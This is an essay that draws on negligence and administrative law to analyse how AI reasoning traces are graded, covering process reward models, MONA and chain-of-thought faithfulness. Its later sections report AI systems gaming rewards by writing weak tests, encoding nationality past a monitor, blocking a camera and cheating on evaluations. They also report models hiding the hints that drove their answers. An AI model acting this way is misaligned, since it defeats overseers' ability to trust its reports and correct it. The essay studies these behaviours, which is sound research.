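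The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one, and Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant* summarises the majority's reasoning. Under the *Bolam* test, a professional is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of fellow professionals accepts. The council had no professional qualification in the field and had not reasoned as a qualified person would. The majority still let it rely on the test, because skilled and careful people had mostly chosen the same kind of window. According to Building Law Monthly's *No Negligence in Design of Windows*, the court held that failing to survey professional opinion first did not in itself make the council negligent.

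Lord Justice Sedley dissented. Nobody at the council had considered whether a removable key might trap people in a fire, or compared it with a button. He said that the designer had given up the chance to choose between the alternatives by not getting advice, and that the negligence was the failure to consider them.

People who grade reasoning for a living will probably sympathise with Sedley, because it is hard to defer to a judgment that nobody made. But the majority had a decent answer. If a neighbouring council had held three meetings with the fire service and then fitted identical windows, its tenants would have faced the same danger, and it would be strange if they had no claim while the Adams family did. Sedley's approach also makes causation harder to establish. With the experts evenly divided and key locks in common use, a council that took advice might well have bought the same windows.

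The majority's position depends on somebody having weighed the risk. The council could rely on the judgment of designers elsewhere, who had presumably thought about fires, falls and burglars. In a later case about burst water pipes in a London apartment building, reported in Estates Gazette's *199 Knightsbridge Development Ltd v WSP UK Ltd*, there was no such judgment to rely on. The engineers who had designed the system argued that none of the country's leading practices had spotted the danger of abnormal pressure surges. The court replied that when a professional and everyone else in the field have failed to notice a risk, the *Bolam* test probably does not apply, and the defendant usually has to show what it did and why. It found that the engineers should have recognised the danger. The building's owner still lost, because it could not prove that it would have followed advice to fit protective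 valves.

A defendant's own knowledge can also prevent him from relying on common practice as a defence. Revision World's *Medical Negligence*, a set of study notes, describes *Newell v Goldenberg* (1995), in which a surgeon normally warned patients that about one vasectomy in 2,000 reverses itself. He forgot to tell one couple, and the wife became pregnant. Many surgeons gave no warning, so his omission happened to match a common practice. The judge awarded £500 and said that the *Bolam* test may protect doctors who are behind the times but not those who know better. The judge also thought that surgeons who gave no warning in 1985 were not acting responsibly, so the surgeon would probably have lost even if he had not known of the risk.

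In other cases a defendant's mental limitations can excuse their conduct. Gregson, in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, studies decisions in which English courts accepted that someone had chosen wrongly and still found no negligence. In one, a police driver chasing a suspected stolen car at night skidded on gravel and hit one of the people getting out of it. In another, an auction valuer put two oil paintings at £30 to £50. They sold for £840, and later for more than £88,000 after someone suggested that George Stubbs had painted them. Gregson argues that the reasonable person is only human and sometimes does worse than calm reflection would recommend. He therefore rejects the Learned Hand formula, because a judge can excuse someone who omitted a precaution that was well worth its cost.

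Without such an allowance, Gregson writes, the standard would be what was optimal, or what a computer would have done. He means this as a reason to keep the allowance for people, but it raises the awkward question of whether AI agents should get it too. The largest group of his cases involves time pressure, and another involves repetitive work that dulls attention. An agent doesn't get bored by its three-hundredth deletion of the day, so it can't use the excuse of dulled attention. The valuer's excuse applies better to agents, since any decision-maker can go wrong when estimating from thin evidence.

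### When the law does require a process

Some laws impose a duty to investigate. British safety regulations, for example, require employers to assess the risks of any lifting and carrying they cannot avoid. In a 2008 Court of Appeal case, an employer had made no assessment, and the trial judge accepted that this alone broke the regulations. The dispute was about whether the breach had caused the injury, because a missing assessment never injures anyone directly.

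In *Uren v Corporate Leisure (UK) Ltd and Others* (2010), a man hurt in a pool game at an "It's a Knock Out" fun day complained that the organisers had not assessed the risk properly. The judge said that the issue was whether they had taken reasonable measures to make the game safe, whatever the quality of their assessment, and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial the following year. It explained that a poor assessment can lead to liability if a proper one would probably have produced a precaution that would probably have prevented the injury.

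Company law goes much further towards judging process. Under the American business judgment rule, a court will generally not second-guess a decision by directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran a railcar leasing company called Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share, about 48% above the last market price. His board met at a day's notice, listened to him for twenty minutes, saw no valuation study and approved the sale in about two hours without having read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

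The price may well have been good, but the majority objected that the directors had no sound basis for thinking so. Even so, the directors would have owed damages only if the company had been worth more than $55 a share, and the court sent the case back to have its value determined. The parties settled for $23.5 million. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, which greatly reduced the decision's practical force.

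Chancellor William Allen stated the principle bluntly in the *Caremark* decision (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders accused the directors of failing to supervise the business. Allen wrote that directors are not liable for a decision, even one that a judge later considers stupid or egregious, if they used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. He applied a similarly lenient standard to failures of supervision, under which directors would be liable only for something like an utter failure to try to set up a system that would bring problems to their attention.

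This nearly reverses the windows case. The Welsh council escaped liability because its choice was acceptable, even though it hadn't thought about it, whereas Allen's directors escape liability as long as they think first, even if they choose badly. Much of the difference comes from what a court can assess. Judges can compare two window locks with some expert help, but they don't trust themselves to say what a company should have sold for, and they worry that liability for bad luck would make directors too timid. An overseer who can't tell whether a model's chip design is any good is in much the same position as the court in Allen, but can still check whether the model ran the simulations it needed.

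Van Gorkom also shows how people respond when they know someone will inspect their process. After the decision, boards began routinely buying "fairness opinions", letters in which an investment bank declares a price fair. Some of these letters improve decisions, but others mostly make the board's records look better.

### Would have or could have

American pension law combines a duty to investigate with a separate inquiry into harm, so a single case can show both. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires the people who manage a retirement plan to act with a prudent person's care, and courts read this as including a duty to investigate before deciding. In *Tatum v. RJR*, which began in 2002, the courts took fifteen years to determine what follows when plan managers fail to investigate.

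In 1999 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds (RJR) separated from the food company Nabisco. RJR's retirement plan still offered employees two funds that held Nabisco stock, and the managers decided to remove them. According to NCEO's *Fourth Circuit Ruling Increases Standard of Prudence for Fiduciaries*, the trial court found that the managers had spent very little time on the decision. The plan sold the stock, which later rebounded, and Richard Tatum sued on behalf of the employees who had missed the gain.

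The trial court first considered how the managers had decided. According to Steptoe's *Coulda Woulda Shoulda*, it found that they had relied on a hasty and superficial analysis, which breached their duty of prudence. Whether selling was a good idea did not matter at this stage. This is the main difference from the windows case, where the majority inferred that there had been no breach because the choice was acceptable.

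The breach shifted the burden of proof to RJR, which had to show that its carelessness had not caused the loss. The trial court held in 2013 that RJR had done so, because a prudent manager *could have* made the same decision. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed by two to one. Writing for the majority in *Richard Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee*, Judge Motz (2014) required RJR to show that a prudent manager *would have* made the same decision.

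The choice between "could" and "would" can easily change the verdict. Suppose ten prudent managers had looked into the Nabisco funds properly, and three would have sold and seven waited. RJR would win under the trial court's test, because a prudent manager could have sold, but lose under Motz's, because a prudent manager probably would not have. If the numbers were reversed, RJR would win under both.

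The law allows some latitude because careful people disagree, and a "could have" test extends that latitude to careless people. The majority in the windows case used roughly this test when it asked whether a skilled person might reasonably have chosen the key lock. A "would have" test denies the latitude to anyone who didn't take care over the decision. But when several options are sensible, there may be no fact about which one a prudent person would have picked, and the result then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The Welsh council might have passed even this harder test, because most careful designers had chosen as it did.

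The trial court looked at the evidence again and found that a prudent manager would have sold at the same time and in the same way, so RJR passed this test too. The Fourth Circuit affirmed in *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2017). RJR therefore owed nothing, even though its managers had breached their duty and the employees had missed a large gain.

That result makes sense for a court awarding compensation, because damages are supposed to put people where they would have been without the wrong, and careful managers would have left these employees in the same place. It makes much less sense as advice to RJR about its pension committee. Nobody would want people who decide that way to handle the next decision, even if they happened to sell this time when a careful manager would have.

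### Grading people on how they decide

If supervision is meant to improve the next decision, it matters whether people decide better when their methods are judged. Simonson and Staw tested this in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). They asked students which of two beers a company should promote, told them their choice had sold badly, and then had them divide a second budget between the two. Students told that their decision process would be evaluated put less of the new money into their first choice than students told that their results would be evaluated. The students judged on results seem to have been trying to prove their first choice right.

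In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants for probability judgments. Some expected to have to explain how they made their judgments, and others expected to answer only for the judgments' accuracy. Accountability for procedure improved calibration, meaning that things people called 70% likely turned out to be true closer to 70% of the time. Accountability for accuracy did not improve calibration and tended to make the judgments noisier.

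Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this field in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reach their conclusions. The audience must have a legitimate reason to ask, and they must not know its views. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to put the effort into defending what they did.

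Later experiments found that grading the process is not always better than grading the outcome. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability helped when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but it lost its advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another. For instance, a long gap since the last new record suggests that a table of error messages is no longer used, but it suggests little about an archive that somebody opens once a year. Having to account for their process made people more analytical, which helps only when the problem breaks into separate parts.

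In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing knowledge that other people could use. Those who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group.

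Unlike the beer students, the forecasters had a long run of questions with definite answers. Luck averages out over many questions, and people can learn from their scores. On this evidence, outcome supervision should work well where results are plentiful, quick and hard to fake, and badly for rare, delayed failures such as a lost archive.

These experiments all studied people, who change their behaviour because they expect to explain themselves. Training changes a model whether or not it expects to explain itself, so we can't use these results to predict how large the effects would be in models. Lerner and Tetlock's warning about audiences whose views are known probably does apply to models, because a model can also learn what its grader likes, as Bista warned.

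### Correcting an agent that did no harm

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions like the one in the database example, each after a brief check (a 5% risk of losing needed data, against 0.5% after a thorough one), and that the thorough check would have stopped only deletions that did harm. The number of cases in which more care would have changed anything is

1,000 × (0.05 − 0.005) = 45

A court that applied Motz's test to each deletion separately would find that the carelessness caused 45 losses and that five others would have happened anyway. It would have no reason to look at the other 950 deletions. An overseer who used this approach would correct the agent 45 times and reward the same one-minute check 955 times.

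So an action that a court wouldn't penalize can still need correction in training, and the correction should be about the inference. The overseer can accept that the database was safe to delete and still mark down the step from "no new records" to "nobody needs this", because the same inference would lead the agent to delete an archive that people still need. Scoring the whole run as a failure would be a mistake, since it might teach the agent to leave abandoned databases alone. If the agent checks thoroughly and a loss still follows, there is little to fix in its reasoning, and the company would do better to start keeping copies.

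Motz's test can still help an overseer find out how much a careless step mattered. A court has to imagine what a prudent manager would have done, many years after the event and with witnesses on both sides. An overseer can restore a copy of the test environment, give the agent the logs and the owner's reply, and run the task again 20 times. If the agent deletes the database in 18 of those runs, the missing check probably made no difference, but if it does so in only three, the agent was lucky. The reruns show what this model does with better information, which may not be what a careful one would do, so somebody still has to read a few of them.

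## How a model's reasoning is graded step by step

Training a model produces far more reasoning traces than people can read, so developers who want every step graded train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade them. Most research on these models is in mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer and researchers can see what the step scores add beyond that check.

### From a trace to a score

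Researchers usually divide a trace into steps by splitting it at line breaks. A person or an automatic method labels each step correct or incorrect, and the process reward model learns from these examples to predict the label of a new step. An outcome reward model learns only to predict whether the final answer is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact formulas for both. With x for the task, z for a step and y for the final answer, they become

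p = ORM(x, z₁, …, z_T, y)

p_t = PRM(x, z₁, …, z_t)

Here p is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct, and p_t is the estimated probability that step t is correct, given the steps before it.

A short trace in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but wrote along the way that "there are 2 days in a day". The labels below follow the paper's rule that everything from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect. The probabilities are made up.

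| Step | Label | p_t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | 0.98 |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Incorrect | 0.10 |
| The answer is 12 | Incorrect | 0.60 |

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step probabilities to estimate the chance that a whole solution is free of mistakes. Here that is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.60, or about 0.06. A version with a sensible second step might get 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Both versions would get full marks if only the final answer were checked.

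A developer can use such scores to choose among answers, by generating many solutions and keeping the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-N selection. The developer can also use the scores as a reward in training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* takes the share of steps that are correct and mixes it with the outcome reward:

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

If λ is 0.5, the face-mask solution scores 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.67. The automatic check in that paper would have given it a higher score, because it compares only the calculation in each step with a reference solution, and 6 × 2 = 12 is the expected calculation.

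Multiplying step scores is much stricter than averaging them when a trace is long. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 of the steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the database example, one bad inference was enough to lose the data, and high scores for the other steps shouldn't make up for it. Multiplying penalises long solutions slightly even when nothing is wrong. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, and it worked almost as well in Lightman and colleagues' tests.

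### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using grade-school word problems. One version of their model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%.

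The team then had annotators look for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers, using 200 problems for each model. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the solutions from the outcome-trained version and in 11.4% of those from the version trained to imitate people. These flawed solutions are like careless decisions that turn out well, and checking only the final answers would have missed all of them. The gap is less certain than it looks because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one were enough.

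Reward models greatly reduced the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning. When a process reward model chose among 96 solutions from the version trained to imitate people, that share fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. An outcome reward model reduced it to 4.4%, which was surprising because it had learned only from whether final answers were right. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer.

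They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Delaware courts take much the same approach to directors' decisions.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, competition mathematics and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They normally stopped at the first negative step. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the current reward model, so each of these probably contained a mistake the reward model had missed. The labellers knew the correct final answer, which could have influenced what they noticed.

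For each of 500 test problems, the team generated 1,860 solutions and used the process reward model to choose one. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than an outcome reward model's. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. These comparisons were a little unfair because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The team therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to supply the labels, and the models trained on step labels again did better.

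Lightman and colleagues think this is because a step label shows where the error is. Most attempts at a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label showing only that another attempt failed. It learns more from labels showing that the first six steps were fine and the seventh was not.

The process reward model still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways for this to happen but did not account for Bob having two balls of the same colour after Alice's move, either of which he could return. It gave a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the reward model accepted the faulty step. Lightman and colleagues tested the reward model only on choosing among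 finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores, so their results don't show that step rewards produce better reasoning.

### Labels from continuations

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. A popular substitute, used in a 2024 method called Math-Shepherd, is to have the model continue from a given step several times and count how many continuations reach the right answer. If k of N continuations succeed, the step's value is

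v = k / N

Developers can use v directly as a "soft" label, or convert it into a "hard" label by counting the step as correct if v reaches a threshold. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers who apply process reward models to agents also have to estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes, because it is rarely clear whether a single action was correct.

Suppose an overseer does this with the database, in a test copy of the company's systems where the owner does remember the tax return. The result is good if the tax records survive. In one trace, the agent notes that a lack of new records doesn't show whether anybody reads the old ones, and it decides to check the access logs. That step is sound. But the logs go back only six months and show no readers, so the agent deletes the data in six of eight continuations. In the other two, it also asks the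 owner, who tells it to stop. In another trace, the agent concludes from the lack of new records that nobody needs the database. That step is flawed, but in three of eight continuations the agent asks the owner for confirmation just before the deletion and learns of the mistake.

| Step | Good results | Soft label | Hard label, if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: check who reads the data | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
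| Flawed: assume nobody does | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct |

The soft label is higher for the flawed step than for the sound one, and the hard label is the same for both. If the overseer required three successes, the flawed step would pass and the sound one would fail. Chance makes the labels even less reliable. If the sound step leads to a good result a quarter of the time, all eight continuations will fail in about one case in ten (0.75⁸), and even the most lenient hard label will be "incorrect".

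Eight continuations are better evidence than the single run that happened because they average out some of the luck, but using them still means judging a step by its results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd's estimates as anchored to the final target, and they depend heavily on how well the model handles the steps that follow. Like reruns, continuations are more useful for causation than for breach. More of them would show more precisely how much a step changed the chances of a good result, but not whether "no new records" was a good reason to think that nobody needed the data.

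Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much the source of the labels matters. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained reward models on step labels from people, an AI grader and continuations. It then tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score in the table combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model can't score well by passing every solution. The last column shows how often each reward model chose a right answer from eight candidates.

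| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI grader | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, despite being the fewest, and continuations were the worst. The best-of-8 test reversed this order, but the scores differed by only a point. Choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three reward models.

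The reversal plausibly occurred because the solutions often had right answers but faulty steps, especially on hard problems, and a reward model that marks such solutions down gets no credit when only the chosen answer counts. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the faulty step 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Four publicly available reward models had in effect become outcome graders, giving their lowest score to the final step, which typically contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

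Zhang and colleagues still used continuations to filter their data, keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the AI grader agreed on the location of the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the AI grader's labels. Their final process reward model, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on a larger filtered set, scored 78.3 at finding errors. An outcome reward model of the same size scored only 38.9, yet it chose right answers almost as often, 68.9% of the time compared with 69.3%. Step labels therefore add little for a developer who only wants right answers, but they help a lot in finding where the reasoning failed.

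Even a good step grader can flag the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, explain that an early mistake may look plausible until a later step exposes it. A grader might accept an agent's claim that a database with no new records is "inactive" and object only when the agent deletes it. The paper proposes checking whether each step is supported by the earlier ones and properly supports the next.

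### When grading the outcome is enough

Most training on problems with checkable answers still rewards only the final answer, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Step scores call for caution partly because a model can learn to game them, as *VeriGate* warned.

Outcome-only training can also teach a grader a surprising amount about steps. Fan and colleagues had a model write out its thoughts about a solution, label each step and predict whether the final answer was right, and they rewarded it only for that last prediction. With about 3,200 training examples, their small grader scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, well above the 78.3 of the Qwen team's much larger process reward model. They explain when this should work with an inequality:

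I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the amount of information that the grader's written thoughts (Z) contain about which steps are valid (Y). It must be large if the outcome (D) is hard to predict without thinking, the grader's error rate (P_e) is low, and the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome. R is what the grader has represented before it starts to think.

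The last condition usually holds in mathematics but fails badly in the database example. At the made-up rates used earlier, deletions end well 19 times in 20 after a brief check and 199 times in 200 after a thorough one. A grader could predict a good outcome every time, almost always be right, and never learn to tell a brief check from a thorough one. Fan and colleagues' gains on agent tasks were indeed smaller. The same grader's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and another model got worse on one of the four tasks.

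*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compared step and outcome rewards in a very small model solving grade-school problems. The model got 63.7% of answers right when only steps were rewarded and 53.8% when only outcomes were. But on a sample of 45 questions, just 22% of the traces from step-only training were logically valid, compared with 40% from outcome-only training. Because every correct step earned credit, the model tended to write too many steps, and long traces often contradicted themselves. Combining the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, gave 61.1% right answers and 60% valid traces. The sample is too small for precise comparisons, but it suggests that rewarding correct steps doesn't necessarily produce a coherent argument.

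Emadi notes a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that outcome and process supervision need broadly comparable amounts of data in standard settings. He argues that long chains of reasoning are different because each step weakens the connection between an early mistake and the outcome. If each step preserves 85% of the signal, about 20% remains after ten steps and 0.03% after fifty. In a long enough chain, a developer would need an impractical number of outcomes to learn which early steps were bad, so intermediate checks become necessary.

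### Approving an action before its results are known

Step rewards alone do not keep later results out of the grade. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, an action gets credit for its own reward and for those that follow:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but helps it to cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with

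r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, and later results do not change it.

This is close to negligence law's ex ante standard. An overseer would give the deletion after a one-minute check a low score, even if nobody ever needed the data. A deletion that the forgetful owner had confirmed would get a high score, and would keep it even when the owner turned out to need the data for a tax return. But the method depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer also believes that old databases are useless, the agent will learn to delete them, and the resulting losses will not change its reward.

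Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three simple settings where a model can get more reward by cheating. In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

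In a loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same finances left "very little disposable income". The monitor did not penalise this, although the written reasons were not the real ones. When the model was trained with MONA instead, changing the nationality did not change the decisions.

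The third setting was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval from results. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. This procedure is almost the same as labelling a step by its continuations, which they rule out for MONA. They expect that an overseer will often do best to predict how useful an action will be without observing what the agent does next.

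MONA lowers performance because an agent will not learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of the time. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

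*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid with the camera. In the original team's released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so the poor performance may mostly reflect too little training. An agent that rarely finishes the task also has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

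## Whether the written reasons are the real reasons

Anyone who grades a reasoning trace assumes that the text is related to why the model acted. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, it sometimes wasn't. The model wrote about a teacher's disposable income when her nationality had decided the application. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. If it is low, the overseer learns little about the decision by grading the trace. Negligence law is of limited help here because it mostly judges conduct. The law on government agencies helps more because officials usually have to explain their decisions in writing.

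### Holding officials to their reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a utility company's managers bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was reviewing the company's reorganisation plan. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. It said that earlier court decisions barred people in their position from such dealings. The Supreme Court read the decisions and disagreed. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better reason, based on its experience of reorganisations. The Court refused to consider it because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order. The SEC then reconsidered the case, reached the same result for the better reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

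The Welsh council in the windows case escaped liability through a justification it had never thought of. An agency can't defend a decision that way, partly because Congress gave the choice to the agency, and a court that supplied the reasons would be making the choice itself. An overseer can apply the same rule to an AI agent. The agent that deleted the database wrote down two facts, and the overseer should judge its reasoning on those alone, even if someone later thinks of a good argument for the deletion.

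*Chenery* holds officials to their stated reasons but doesn't test whether they meant them. The Supreme Court considered that issue in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for someone to request it. By five to four, the Court found the explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back, and the government then dropped the question.

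Chief Justice Roberts had already concluded that adding the question was within the range of reasonable choices, so the decision failed only because of the false reason. He also accepted that officials often have political motives they don't mention, and that courts shouldn't overturn a decision on that ground alone. But the only reason Ross gave didn't match what he had done. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before rejected an otherwise adequate reason merely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. Anyone who read only Ross's memo would have found it acceptable, because the evidence of the mismatch was in the emails around it.

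Courts also consider when a record was written and for whom. American courts generally admit a record that a person with knowledge made at or near the time, as part of a regular activity, unless there is reason to distrust it. Hospital notes usually qualify. A nurse who records a dose doesn't yet know how the patient will fare. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered as evidence a statement its engineer had given two days after a crossing accident. The engineer had since died, but the Supreme Court excluded it because such accident reports mainly serve litigation rather than the running of trains.

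Notes made on the spot can have the same weakness. Doctors know that lawyers and insurers may read their notes, and "risks discussed, patient understands" is quick to type. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared trainee emergency doctors' notes with observations and recordings of 180 patient visits. Recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the doctors noted asking about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those noted as examined. The observers may have missed some things, but much of the gap seems more likely to come from American payment rules at the time, which rewarded longer lists.

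### Testing a trace with a planted hint

Unlike a court, which has to search for a hidden reason, a researcher can give a model a known reason to choose an answer. The researcher asks the model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others would be awkward to admit using, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint,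 the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the team corrected for that. If p is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, q the share that move to some other option, and n the number of options, then the share of switches that the hint really caused is about

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

Suppose a question has four options and, after a hint is added, 30% of answers move to the hinted option and 6% move to the other two combined. Those two gained 3% each with no hint pointing to them, so about 3% would have moved to the hinted option anyway. That is a tenth of the 30%, so α is 0.9, and a raw score of 18% becomes 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20%.

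The unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain why they left out the hint. In another experiment, the team trained a model in six settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of traces.

These numbers are bad, though they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was invented. A model can copy a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. The hint test therefore mostly measures whether a trace is complete. People leave out such influences too. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Roberts would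 have forgiven an official for an incomplete explanation. Still, an overseer can't treat a reason's absence from the trace as evidence that it played no part.

More recent tests cover behaviour that nobody planted. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models often did not mention the cheating in their traces. In some runs, a model wrote about whether a step counted as cheating and then took that step. AISI found these cases with an automated monitor it had checked against known examples, and warned that the monitor may have missed others.

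An incomplete trace can still help catch misconduct. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, in almost every setting it studied, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Its measure, called g-mean² in a summary of *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. By this measure, OpenAI found most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so.

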